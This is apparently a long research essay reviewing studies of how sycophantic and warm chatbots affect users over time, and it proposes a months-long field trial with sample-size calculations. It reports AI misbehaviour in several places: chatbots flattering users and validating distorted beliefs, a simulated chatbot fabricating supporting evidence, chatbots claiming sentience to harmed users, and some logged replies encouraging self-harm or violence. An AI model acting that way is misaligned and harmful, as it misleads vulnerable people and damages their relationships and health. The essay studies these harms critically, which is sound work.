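This trial has the best evidence on habituation. After the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warmer chatbots and partly because they came to like the colder ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate how much people will like warm behaviour in the long run. Study 5 is such a test, with three exchanges per chatbot.

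People may come to enjoy a chatbot less without being any less affected by it. Participants with the warmer chatbots reported 6 points more sadness when their conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

I would be cautious about reading the increase as growing attachment. Each week, people rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise happened in the last week, when the conversations were finished for good, so the answers might have jumped even if attachment had been constant. The finding that people reported more sadness with the warmer chatbots is more secure, because everyone answered the same question at the same times.

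Participants' sense of being understood changed in opposite directions in the two trials. It grew over three weeks with Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot, but fell by an average of 1.7 points a week in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and faster with the warmer chatbots. The questions differed, because Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected. Half of their participants were also discussing policy. The effect of affirmation may also last longer than the effect of a chatbot's claims to have feelings. Until someone tests both in one trial, it isn't safe to say that people feel more understood the longer they use an agreeable chatbot.

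Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health after a month, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no difference in emotional well-being between their chatbots, and Luettgau and colleagues found none a few weeks after a single chat. An average effect on well-being large enough to notice within weeks now looks unlikely, though these results do not exclude harm to a small minority or harm that takes longer than a month to appear.

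Kirk and colleagues followed up a separate group of 1,506 people, who had a single session and answered questions about a month later, with no chats in between. By then, having had a warm or cold chatbot made no significant difference to their answers. But in the four-week group, people who had used the warmer chatbots were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points) and more inclined to believe AI is conscious (by 4.9 points).

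In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the four-week group answered during its final session, while the single-session group answered a month after its only session. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the number of sessions or from how recently people had used the chatbot. This weakens the paper's conclusion that effects on beliefs in AI consciousness need repeated exposure. If little of an effect lasts a month, both groups might have looked the same a month after their last chat. The researchers would have needed to contact the four-week group again later to find out.

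The trial also measured behaviour directly. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Overall, the warmer chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones. A moderately warm chatbot got the most, but the coldest one also got quite a few. The sadness ratings and the goodbyes thus gave somewhat different results for the same month, which is a reason to include behavioural measures in sycophancy trials too.

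### Mathematical users

Researchers can simulate a user for as many sessions as they like without putting anyone at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user to study delusional spiralling, in which people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly according to probability theory.

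She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, and the surer she is of a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then gives her one piece of evidence. Some of the time it reports a randomly chosen true fact, and three in five such facts favour the true claim. The rest of the time it sycophantically gives whatever evidence best supports what she just said, even if that evidence has to be made up.

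The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each supportive reply multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she voices the false claim first and the chatbot supports it, she gives it a 60 per cent probability. That makes her more likely to voice it again and get more support. She passes 99 per cent certainty after 12 more replies supporting the false claim than opposing it, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

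Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The simulated user almost never became 99 per cent sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but did so about half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

Two remedies reduced the problem but did not remove it. A chatbot that could only select true facts still misled some users by choosing facts that fit what they already believed. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better, but if up to half of its replies were sycophantic, they still reached wrong conclusions more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the share was higher, the sycophancy was so obvious that they learned to discount it.

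Experimenters could test this last result, a prediction, on people. If it is right, a warning should protect users better against blatant flattery than against occasional flattery. As in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people can be misled without being vain or reasoning poorly, so just teaching them to think more carefully might fail.

The model can't show how often real people spiral. Chandra and colleagues say they set its values arbitrarily, though they chose plausible ones and report that the general pattern doesn't depend on them. More importantly, the simulated user forgets nothing (r = 1 in the formula above), never habituates to agreement and has no friends or other sources of information. Build-up is one of the model's assumptions, so the simulations can't be evidence that it happens.

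Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, nobody should be surprised that humans are too. I don't think this follows as easily as it seems to, because a flawed reasoner with several sources of information may be safer than a perfect one who can only ask the chatbot. Nora reasons less well than the ideal user, but she can ring her sister, look something up, or get bored and close the app.

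### Simulated participants

Some researchers replace parts of the experiment with language models. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated 20 students who chat, quarrel and make up according to fixed rules. When stressed, a student may consult a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is instructed to respond in one of six styles, including affirming and blaming. In a second call, the same model processes the exchange and sets how much the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI change.

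After 50 simulated days, the affirming chatbot had left students in all ten classrooms less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than students with no chatbot. The simulation's rules partly explain this consistency, which would be impressive in real schools. Every way of coping without the chatbot raises a student's self-reliance, and nothing lowers it in classrooms with no chatbot, so the comparison group could only improve.

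Tamai and Dan acknowledge this, and that their variables do not measure effects on human users. In their main version, the affirming chatbot slightly lowered stress, but it raised stress when they scaled down the changes that the second model assigned. That model's ratings also depended on the label attached to each conversation. Researchers can't rescale participants' responses in this way in a human trial, but the results don't depend on a language model's estimate of how a person would feel.

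Unlike the mathematical user, the simulated students interact with other people. A student who turns to the chatbot may miss a conversation with a classmate, and one student's quarrel affects another. Human trials could measure such effects on others by surveying participants' friends. But the simulated friendships are much simpler than real ones. A student who approaches a classmate after a quarrel always makes up with them, which Nora can't count on when she rings her friend. A simulated student who consults the chatbot instead can therefore miss a reconciliation that was certain to work.

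## Records of real chatbot use

Many people already tell chatbots about their quarrels, and the companies that run the chatbots keep records of these conversations. These logs have several advantages over experiments. Users bring their own problems, choose to consult a chatbot, and talk to the model the company actually released. Some come back every night for months. Logs can also be large enough to contain events too rare for an experiment. A set of 1.5 million conversations should contain about 150 cases of something that happens in 1 conversation in 10,000.

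Logs leave out most of what happens outside the chat. If Nora asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to cancel plans with a friend, the log has her account, the reply and perhaps a closing "thanks, I won't text her then". Nobody reading it can tell whether she texted her friend anyway, how the friend would describe what happened, or what Nora would have done without a chatbot. Nobody randomly assigned her to a more or less sycophantic model, so there is no proper comparison group. Outside researchers usually can't see the logs and rely on what companies publish or users share.

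Two studies used logs from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers people who asked what they should do in their personal lives. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues instead collected logs from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.

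| | Anthropic | Sharma and colleagues | Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 37,657 requests for guidance, from 1 million conversations in March and April 2026 | 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 | 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations |
| Selection | Random sample, filtered for unique users and for questions about what to do | Random sample, minus irrelevant or malicious chats | Volunteers, including members of a support group and people featured in the press |
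| Who labelled it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 for screening, Claude Opus 4.5 for ratings | Gemini 3 Flash, with checks by the researchers |
| Later outcomes | None | Only what users mentioned in the same conversation | Users' or relatives' accounts, some backed by journalists, but no diagnoses |

### Flattery in everyday advice

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25 per cent when people asked about relationships and 38 per cent when they asked about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12 per cent of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 = 0.33).

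These rates look low beside Cheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as their sycophantic chatbot did. The two studies tested different models and also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements, while Anthropic's grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly, so a chatbot could endorse what someone did and still meet Anthropic's criteria.

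Anthropic also objects to overconfident verdicts based on one person's account, such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. This is a sensible criterion because a grader can apply it without knowing who was really at fault. If Claude tells Nora that her friend is certainly selfish, it has gone beyond the evidence even if the friend is selfish. But one Claude model graded others, and it may apply the same standard of frankness as they do. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

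Anthropic suggests that Claude is more sycophantic in relationship conversations partly because users push back more. They did so in 21 per cent of these conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. The extra pushback can't explain much of the difference between topics. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, six more percentage points would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point (0.06 × 9 = 0.54). The comparison is also biased, because Claude can fail to hold its position only if someone challenges it. Anthropic's other explanation, that users give Claude only one side of the story, seems more promising.

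The filter for unique users keeps a few heavy users from dominating the figures, but it hides what happens to someone who asks about the same friend every night. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. In 22 per cent of cases, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

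### Conversations that go badly wrong

Sharma and colleagues rated conversations from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort what users believe. Agreeing with a small factual error counted as mild, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counted as severe. Severe cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1,140 in the sample. The researchers used similar scales to rate conversations in which users hand moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

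Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. Nora's question about her friend's motives is therefore fairly typical of these conversations, though most such questions don't lead to delusions.

When rates are this low, even an accurate classifier can distort the count. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,500 as severe, it would produce about 600 false alarms in 1.5 million, more than half of the 1,140. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale many moderate cases could still be rated severe. The screening step also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the count too low. The researchers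 warn against treating their figures as precise.

They also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values. One group of about 50 had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many regretted it, and the summary includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are closer than anything in the experiments to the later links in Nora's chain, where somebody acts on the advice and a relationship suffers.

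Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a probable lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. Unreported harms would make the true rates higher, but some of the people the researchers counted might have sent an equally angry message without Claude and regretted it too. The chatbot may therefore have harmed more or fewer people than the study detected.

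In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Ratings were also above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because those conversations often contained regret. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, but the pattern fits the experiments in which participants liked an affirming chatbot, and it suggests that approval drops only once people notice that something has gone wrong.

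### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 users, one of whom took their own life. Users came to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel, that they had supernatural powers, or that the chatbot was conscious. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was.

The article gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as "more than 70%" in one place and "more than 80%" in another. Neither figure is comparable to Anthropic's 9 per cent, which is the share of whole conversations that met a stricter definition. Moore and colleagues count "reflective summary" as a sign of sycophancy, and it appeared in 36.3 per cent of messages. In a reflective summary, the chatbot restates what the user said to signal understanding, as a good counsellor does. The 37.5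 per cent of messages that attributed grand significance to users or their ideas are better evidence of flattery. In one, the chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that "becomes multi-billion-dollar IP".

Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. They recruited people who reported harm, then dropped logs that contained no evidence of delusions. If chatbots flatter unharmed heavy users just as often, the amount of flattery doesn't explain why these 19 people fared so badly. The researchers state that they are describing only these logs and that their categories can't identify delusional conversations in general.

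They also read the sensitive messages, which the company studies mostly couldn't do for privacy reasons. Gemini flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all of them and kept 82, so 38 per cent were false alarms. For suicidal thoughts, they kept 69 of 81. On a sample of 560 messages from all the categories, Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the humans. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the categories being hard to judge.

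The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 per cent. The article again gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence after messages about it, 33.3 and 17 per cent. These figures don't show how often chatbots in general respond this way, because they come from a few dozen messages by a handful of people in unusually long and strange conversations.

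### Case reports and lawsuits

Some of these 19 people had already appeared in news stories. Moore and colleagues cite similar cases from a psychiatric report on one person and a search of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. They also cite seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that include dependency, delusions and suicide.

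Cases like these are evidence that a harm may occur. A single log of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user is enough to show that its safeguards don't always work. A detailed case can also suggest what to measure. If a chatbot dismissed a user's doubts about a delusion each time they came back, researchers could test whether dismissing doubts makes false beliefs last longer.

A collection of cases can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar people used a chatbot without harm, or came to harm without telling a journalist, doctor or lawyer. It also can't establish the cause. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people developed a psychosis each year whatever software they used. Among 900 million ChatGPT users, that would be 270,000 people a year, and many would have discussed their beliefs with the chatbot beforehand. Their logs would be alarming to read even if the chatbot had no effect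 on them, and would look much the same as the logs of people it had made worse.

Lawsuits are also limited as evidence because a complaint sets out one side's allegations, and lawyers choose which cases to bring and which messages to quote. A court may eventually decide whether a company is responsible for one person's death, but researchers couldn't use that decision to estimate how often such deaths happen.

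### Distress may come first

If distressed people use chatbots more than others do, chatbot use and distress will be correlated even if chatbots do no harm. This is called *reverse causation*.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About a tenth used generative AI daily, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30 per cent higher, as Malay Mail (2026) reports. Depressed people would need only a slight preference for AI to produce that result. If AI had no effect on mood, but 12.6 per cent of depressed people used it daily compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, the ratio of the odds would be

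(0.126 / 0.874) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 1.30.

It isn't clear which age group had the strongest link between daily AI use and depressive symptoms. epocrates' *Daily AI use tied to higher depressive symptoms* (2026) says it was strongest among younger users and those who used AI for personal tasks, but HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as finding 50 per cent greater odds among daily users aged 45 to 64.

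What people use AI for also seems to matter. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall use was not associated with depressive symptoms after adjustment for other factors. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. Here too, the symptoms may have come before the AI use.

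*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use first and depression later, using survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025. In an emulated trial, analysts specify the randomised trial they would ideally run and imitate it with existing data. People who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 (95 per cent interval −0.94 to +0.59). The study therefore found no sign of harm, and a large average increase in symptoms is unlikely.

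This null result deserves at least as much weight as the survey with the 30 per cent figure, because later depression can't have caused earlier use. But only 3,109 of 19,099 people returned for the follow-up, and the result would be misleading if those who had become depressed were less likely to return. The result also covers AI use of every kind, not sycophantic advice in particular.

Researchers with access to a company's logs can study conversations more directly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations to find emotional content such as expressions of affection or requests for support. They also collected 4,076 responses to a short survey that appeared in ChatGPT, and linked about 400 people's answers to their conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a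 friend had more emotional conversations.

The survey mostly measured how people saw ChatGPT, and it covered only users who chose to answer. The classifiers also weren't designed to measure sycophancy as such. Phang and colleagues followed around 6,000 heavy users of voice mode and found that the emotional content of their conversations stayed level or declined over time for most, but increased for a minority. They could not tell whether the increases were caused by the chatbot's behaviour or by events in people's lives, such as a breakup.

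Voice mode is an unusually clear example of how logs can mislead about cause and effect. In the logs, most of the classifiers detected emotional content 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when Fang and colleagues' four-week trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They conclude that people who want such conversations tend to choose voice. The trial gave many participants set topics, which may have hidden some of the effect, but a difference as large as the one in the logs should still have been visible.

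People who want agreement may talk in ways that get it. Suppose Nora writes "I was right to cancel, wasn't I?" when she is distressed and "How do I make it up to her?" when she is calmer. The same chatbot might affirm her in the first case and help her apologize in the second. Affirmation would then be correlated in the logs with distress and with not apologizing, although Nora's state of mind came first and shaped the whole exchange.

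Sharma and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since in the conversations involving distorted beliefs, users usually asked for validation and built on it. Potential for distortion was also more common among vulnerable users. However, the same model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score high on both.

Reverse causation doesn't fully explain the link between heavier chatbot use and reduced social contact. In the four-week trial, people who were less sociable at the start used the chatbot more, but the correlation was tiny (r = −0.09). The correlation between heavier use and a later decline in social contact was larger (r = −0.217), and heavier use still predicted less social contact after the analysis controlled for people's starting levels. Something else during the month, such as an illness that kept someone at home,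 could still have caused both. The two effects could also reinforce each other, with distress leading Nora to seek agreement and the agreement keeping her away from people who might have helped.

### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

A *natural experiment* is an event that changes how people are treated for reasons unrelated to them. It helps with reverse causation because the people affected didn't cause the change. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o has some features of a natural experiment.

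According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout of the new version began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company had trained the model with an extra signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

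By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Suppose two women each quarrelled with a friend and asked ChatGPT who was right, one on Saturday 12 April and the other on Saturday 26 April. The second got a more sycophantic model because of when she asked, not because she was more distressed or more eager for praise. If people who asked when she did apologised less often than people who asked two weeks earlier or a week later, differences in their personalities would be an unlikely explanation.

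Gradual changes are much harder to interpret than sudden ones. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations became more common in Claude's user-feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took place over several months, during which different people may have started using or rating Claude, and existing users may have become more willing to confide in it. The researchers don't attribute the rise to either model.

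To use the GPT-4o update, researchers would need to know when each person received the new version, since the rollout took two days and the first fix came before the full withdrawal. They would need replies from before, during and after the weekend to measure how much more sycophantic the model became and what else changed, because the update also involved memory and fresher data. Most importantly, they would need dated information on what users did outside the chat, such as whether they apologised after a quarrel, and the same information about people who used a different chatbot or none. OpenAI has the first two kinds of data. The third would have to come from surveys or other records that happened to cover those days, or from asking people to recall events long afterwards.

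Users had the full version of the ChatGPT update for only about three days before OpenAI changed the model's instructions. Their chats could therefore show immediate effects, such as a spoiled apology, but not the effects of a year of flattery. Users who read news about the problem may also have started to discount what ChatGPT told them.

OpenAI had run a more controlled comparison before the launch. It gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it, partly because of the test. OpenAI says such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a user who liked being told that her friend was to blame would have counted in the new model's favour.

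## Field studies that could show lasting harm

A sycophantic chatbot has done a user lasting harm if some part of the user's life went worse than it would have with a different chatbot, and was still worse after they stopped using it. To test for such harm, a study needs to measure an outcome in people's conduct, relationships or functioning, such as whether they apologise, keep their friends or hold down a job. It also needs to state what the chatbot is being compared with and take a measurement after the exposure ends.

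An attitude and the damage it causes can last for different lengths of time. Suppose an AI's flattery makes Nora certain for two weeks that she was right, and she ignores her friend's messages until the friend gives up. By the third week Nora is no longer certain, but the friendship is over. Researchers who measured only her certainty would conclude that the effect had worn off. Another user might stay sure of himself for years without treating his friends any worse.

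Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as worse. If Nora's friend had bullied her for years, losing touch could be a relief. Random assignment spreads such friendships about evenly across the groups, so a higher rate of broken friendships in one group would still be some evidence of harm. The evidence would be stronger if the people involved also regretted the break.

### Finding out what happened to a friendship

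The simplest measure is whether Nora and her friend are in contact again. Three months after the quarrel, researchers can ask Nora when they last spoke, who got in touch first and whether anyone apologised. These questions are about events, so they leave less room for interpretation than a rating of willingness to make amends, though Nora may wrongly remember being the one who rang.

When a participant quarrels with a friend, the friend can give a second account. But if researchers ask for the friend's details after the quarrel, they will mostly reach friends who are still speaking to the participants. They can avoid this by having every participant name five close people before anyone is assigned a chatbot, and asking those people for consent then. If one of the relationships later goes wrong, the researchers can already reach both sides. The friends wouldn't know which chatbot the participant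 had used, so they would have little reason to slant their answers.

Short daily surveys record everyday social contact that people forget by the end of a month. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used eleven of them to ask participants how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. The difference between groups widened day by day, which a single survey at the end would have missed.

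Participants could also share their phones' record of messages to and from the people they named, with dates and senders but no text. The record might show that Nora, who used to write every day, sent nothing for 19 days. To see whether she apologised, researchers would have to read the messages, and they should get the friend's consent for that too. A gap in the messages doesn't prove that the two had stopped speaking, because they might have met or talked on the phone.

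### Experiments that take the product away

Early experiments on Facebook were as brief as most of those on sycophancy. In one, 63 students looked at either their own profile or a mirror for three minutes, and in another, 86 students posted more status updates than usual for a week. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) lists these in an appendix and reports a much larger experiment. The researchers asked 2,844 users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks, then randomly chose some of them to do it and checked that they had. Those who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news, and still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

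In a later project, academics and researchers at Meta studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). One group stayed off the platform for six weeks and the other for only the first of those weeks. Leaving had little or no effect on political views, but those who left Facebook may have been less likely to vote for Donald Trump, according to Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024). If so, a study that measured only attitudes would have missed the effect on voting.

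Deactivating Facebook or Instagram had small effects on mood. According to the abstract quoted in Slashdot's *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same design to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which included those from other devices. People who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations, p = 0.028) and saw more people in person. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change measurably.

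Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had gone 14 days without AI was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This comes close to the definition of a lasting effect, but it is unclear whether the two groups were using AI equally by then. The 14-day group reported using it less. Usage records showed no significant difference, though only 326 people shared them. If the 14-day group was using AI less, its lower loneliness might have come from that rather than from the earlier two weeks without it.

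The trial also can't show whether sycophancy matters. Participants mostly used ChatGPT to get things done, and some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. An assistant that never flattered anyone could have replaced those conversations too. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, which may have affected their answers.

### A trial in ordinary use

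To isolate the effects of sycophancy, researchers would have to let people keep using an assistant and change how it responds. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found over three weeks would grow or level off over months or years, and nobody appears to have announced a trial long enough to find out. Such a trial could run for 13 months, as follows.

1. Researchers invite adults who already use a popular assistant. They explain that participants will get one of two versions that respond differently to personal questions, and ask permission to survey them and analyse their usage. Participants provide an email address and phone number, and name five people close to them.
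2. Everyone uses the default version for a month while the researchers record how often they ask about relationships and how those relationships are going. People who lose interest during this month leave before the groups exist, so they can't unbalance them.
3. A computer randomly keeps half of the participants on the default version and moves the other half to a less sycophantic one. The developer makes the two as similar as possible in warmth, length and accuracy. Participants aren't told which they have.
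4. For six months, people use the assistant as they like, with its memory on. The researchers don't set topics or pay anyone for using it.
5. Software counts each person's conversations about personal conflicts and scores how far the replies took the user's side. This gives a measured dose. A monthly question asks which other chatbots people have used.
6. A university sends the surveys by email on fixed dates, so that they don't follow directly from a conversation. Questions about friends, work and health come first, and questions about AI come last.
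7. After the six months, everyone gets the less sycophantic version. The researchers survey participants and the people they named three and six months later.

Moving everyone to the less sycophantic version in the last step would end the exposure. If everyone went back to the default instead, exposure would continue for one group and resume for the other. A shrinking difference between the groups could then mean either that the first was recovering or that the second was catching up. Even after everyone moves to the less sycophantic version, the assistant's memory might still contain a note that Nora's friend is selfish. Researchers could test whether this matters by clearing the assistant's memory for a random half of participants.

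A chatbot's memory may not have a large effect. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, with or without memory of earlier sessions. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But everyone chatted every day, so some of the change over time might have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. Five days also isn't long enough for a chatbot to learn much about someone.

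The trial needs to last months because people rarely ask assistants about their relationships. Relationships and personal reflection together made up 3.2 per cent of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected. At that rate, a person who has ten conversations a week would have about eight such conversations in six months, fewer than the 12 that Ibrahim and colleagues fitted into three weeks.

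The analysis should also allow for the possibility that the less sycophantic version does worse. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings even though it flattered them. People might ignore a franker assistant, or stop asking it for advice and lose the useful information it would have given them.

### People who switch or drop out

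Researchers should use *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did afterwards. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app, used this method. Participants opened the app on 3.49 days a week on average, with wide variation, and the analysis included even those who barely used it. Comparing only the keen users with a control group would have mixed up the app's effect with the effect of their motivation.

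Some people given the less sycophantic version will move to a more flattering chatbot. Suppose sycophancy worsens some outcome by 0.10 standard deviations, and 30 per cent of the less sycophantic group switch at once to a rival that flatters as much as the default. The measured difference would be about 0.07, which is the effect a company would want to know if it planned to change its own product while its rivals didn't. To estimate the effect of sycophancy itself, researchers could divide 0.07 by the 70 per cent who stayed, provided that being in the group affected people only through the chatbot they used. Removing the switchers from the data instead would undo the random assignment.

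Intention-to-treat analysis can include people who stop using the assistant if they still answer surveys, but it can't recover what happened to those who stop answering. Suppose 1,000 people use the default assistant and 1,000 use a less sycophantic version, and 100 in each group lose a close friend, so sycophancy has no effect on this outcome. In the less sycophantic group, 200 people resent the assistant's criticism and leave the study, including 40 of the 100 who lost a friend. The rate in that group is then 60 in 800, or 7.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the default group, so the default version would wrongly appear to make people lose friends.

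Zhao and colleagues lost 14 per cent of the group that gave up AI for 14 days and 26 per cent of the group that gave it up for one day, possibly because the bonus for staying off AI was $80 in the first group and $5.71 in the second. Their results were similar when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave, but that method corrects only for traits they had measured. Paying both groups equally for surveys, and continuing to contact people who have stopped using the app, would reduce the problem.

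### How many people it would take

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, or roughly 16/d². For a harm that rises from a rate of p₁ to p₂, the number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The table includes an allowance for people who leave before the final survey. Zhao and colleagues lost 20 per cent of their participants during their study, so anyone planning a 13-month trial should allow for a higher dropout rate.

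| Effect to detect | People per group at the final survey | Recruited per group if 20% leave | Recruited per group if 40% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 400 | 500 | 670 |
| d = 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| d = 0.06, as for mood after leaving Facebook | 4,400 | 5,600 | 7,400 |
| d = 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 10,700 |
| A harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 29,400 | 39,200 |

Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost numbers but does nothing about bias from uneven dropout.

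Ibrahim and colleagues found main effects of about 0.2, but they gave people questionable decisions to discuss. In ordinary use, many people will never mention a quarrel. If a quarter of users do, and sycophancy affects only them, by 0.2, the average effect is 0.05, so the trial needs 6,400 people per group instead of 400. Researchers could use the first month to find people who ask about relationships and enrol only them, but they would then learn nothing about other users.

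A large trial with 6,400 people per group at the final survey would have a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, so an estimate near zero would rule out an average effect as large as 0.05. It still couldn't rule out a doubling of a harm that happens to 1 person in 1,000. To do that, researchers would need to recruit nearly 60,000 people in total, even if only 20 per cent dropped out. If 2 per cent of those invited agreed to take part, they would have to invite about 3 million people, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users but not for a university recruiting on its own.

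### Cheaper designs and what they assume

A company could release a less sycophantic update in some regions earlier than in others, and researchers could compare how outcomes change in each group. Suppose the share of people who make up after a quarrel rises from 50 to 54 per cent in the regions that get the update first, and from 48 to 50 per cent over the same period in the regions still waiting. The update's estimated effect is (54 − 50) − (50 − 48), or 2 percentage points.

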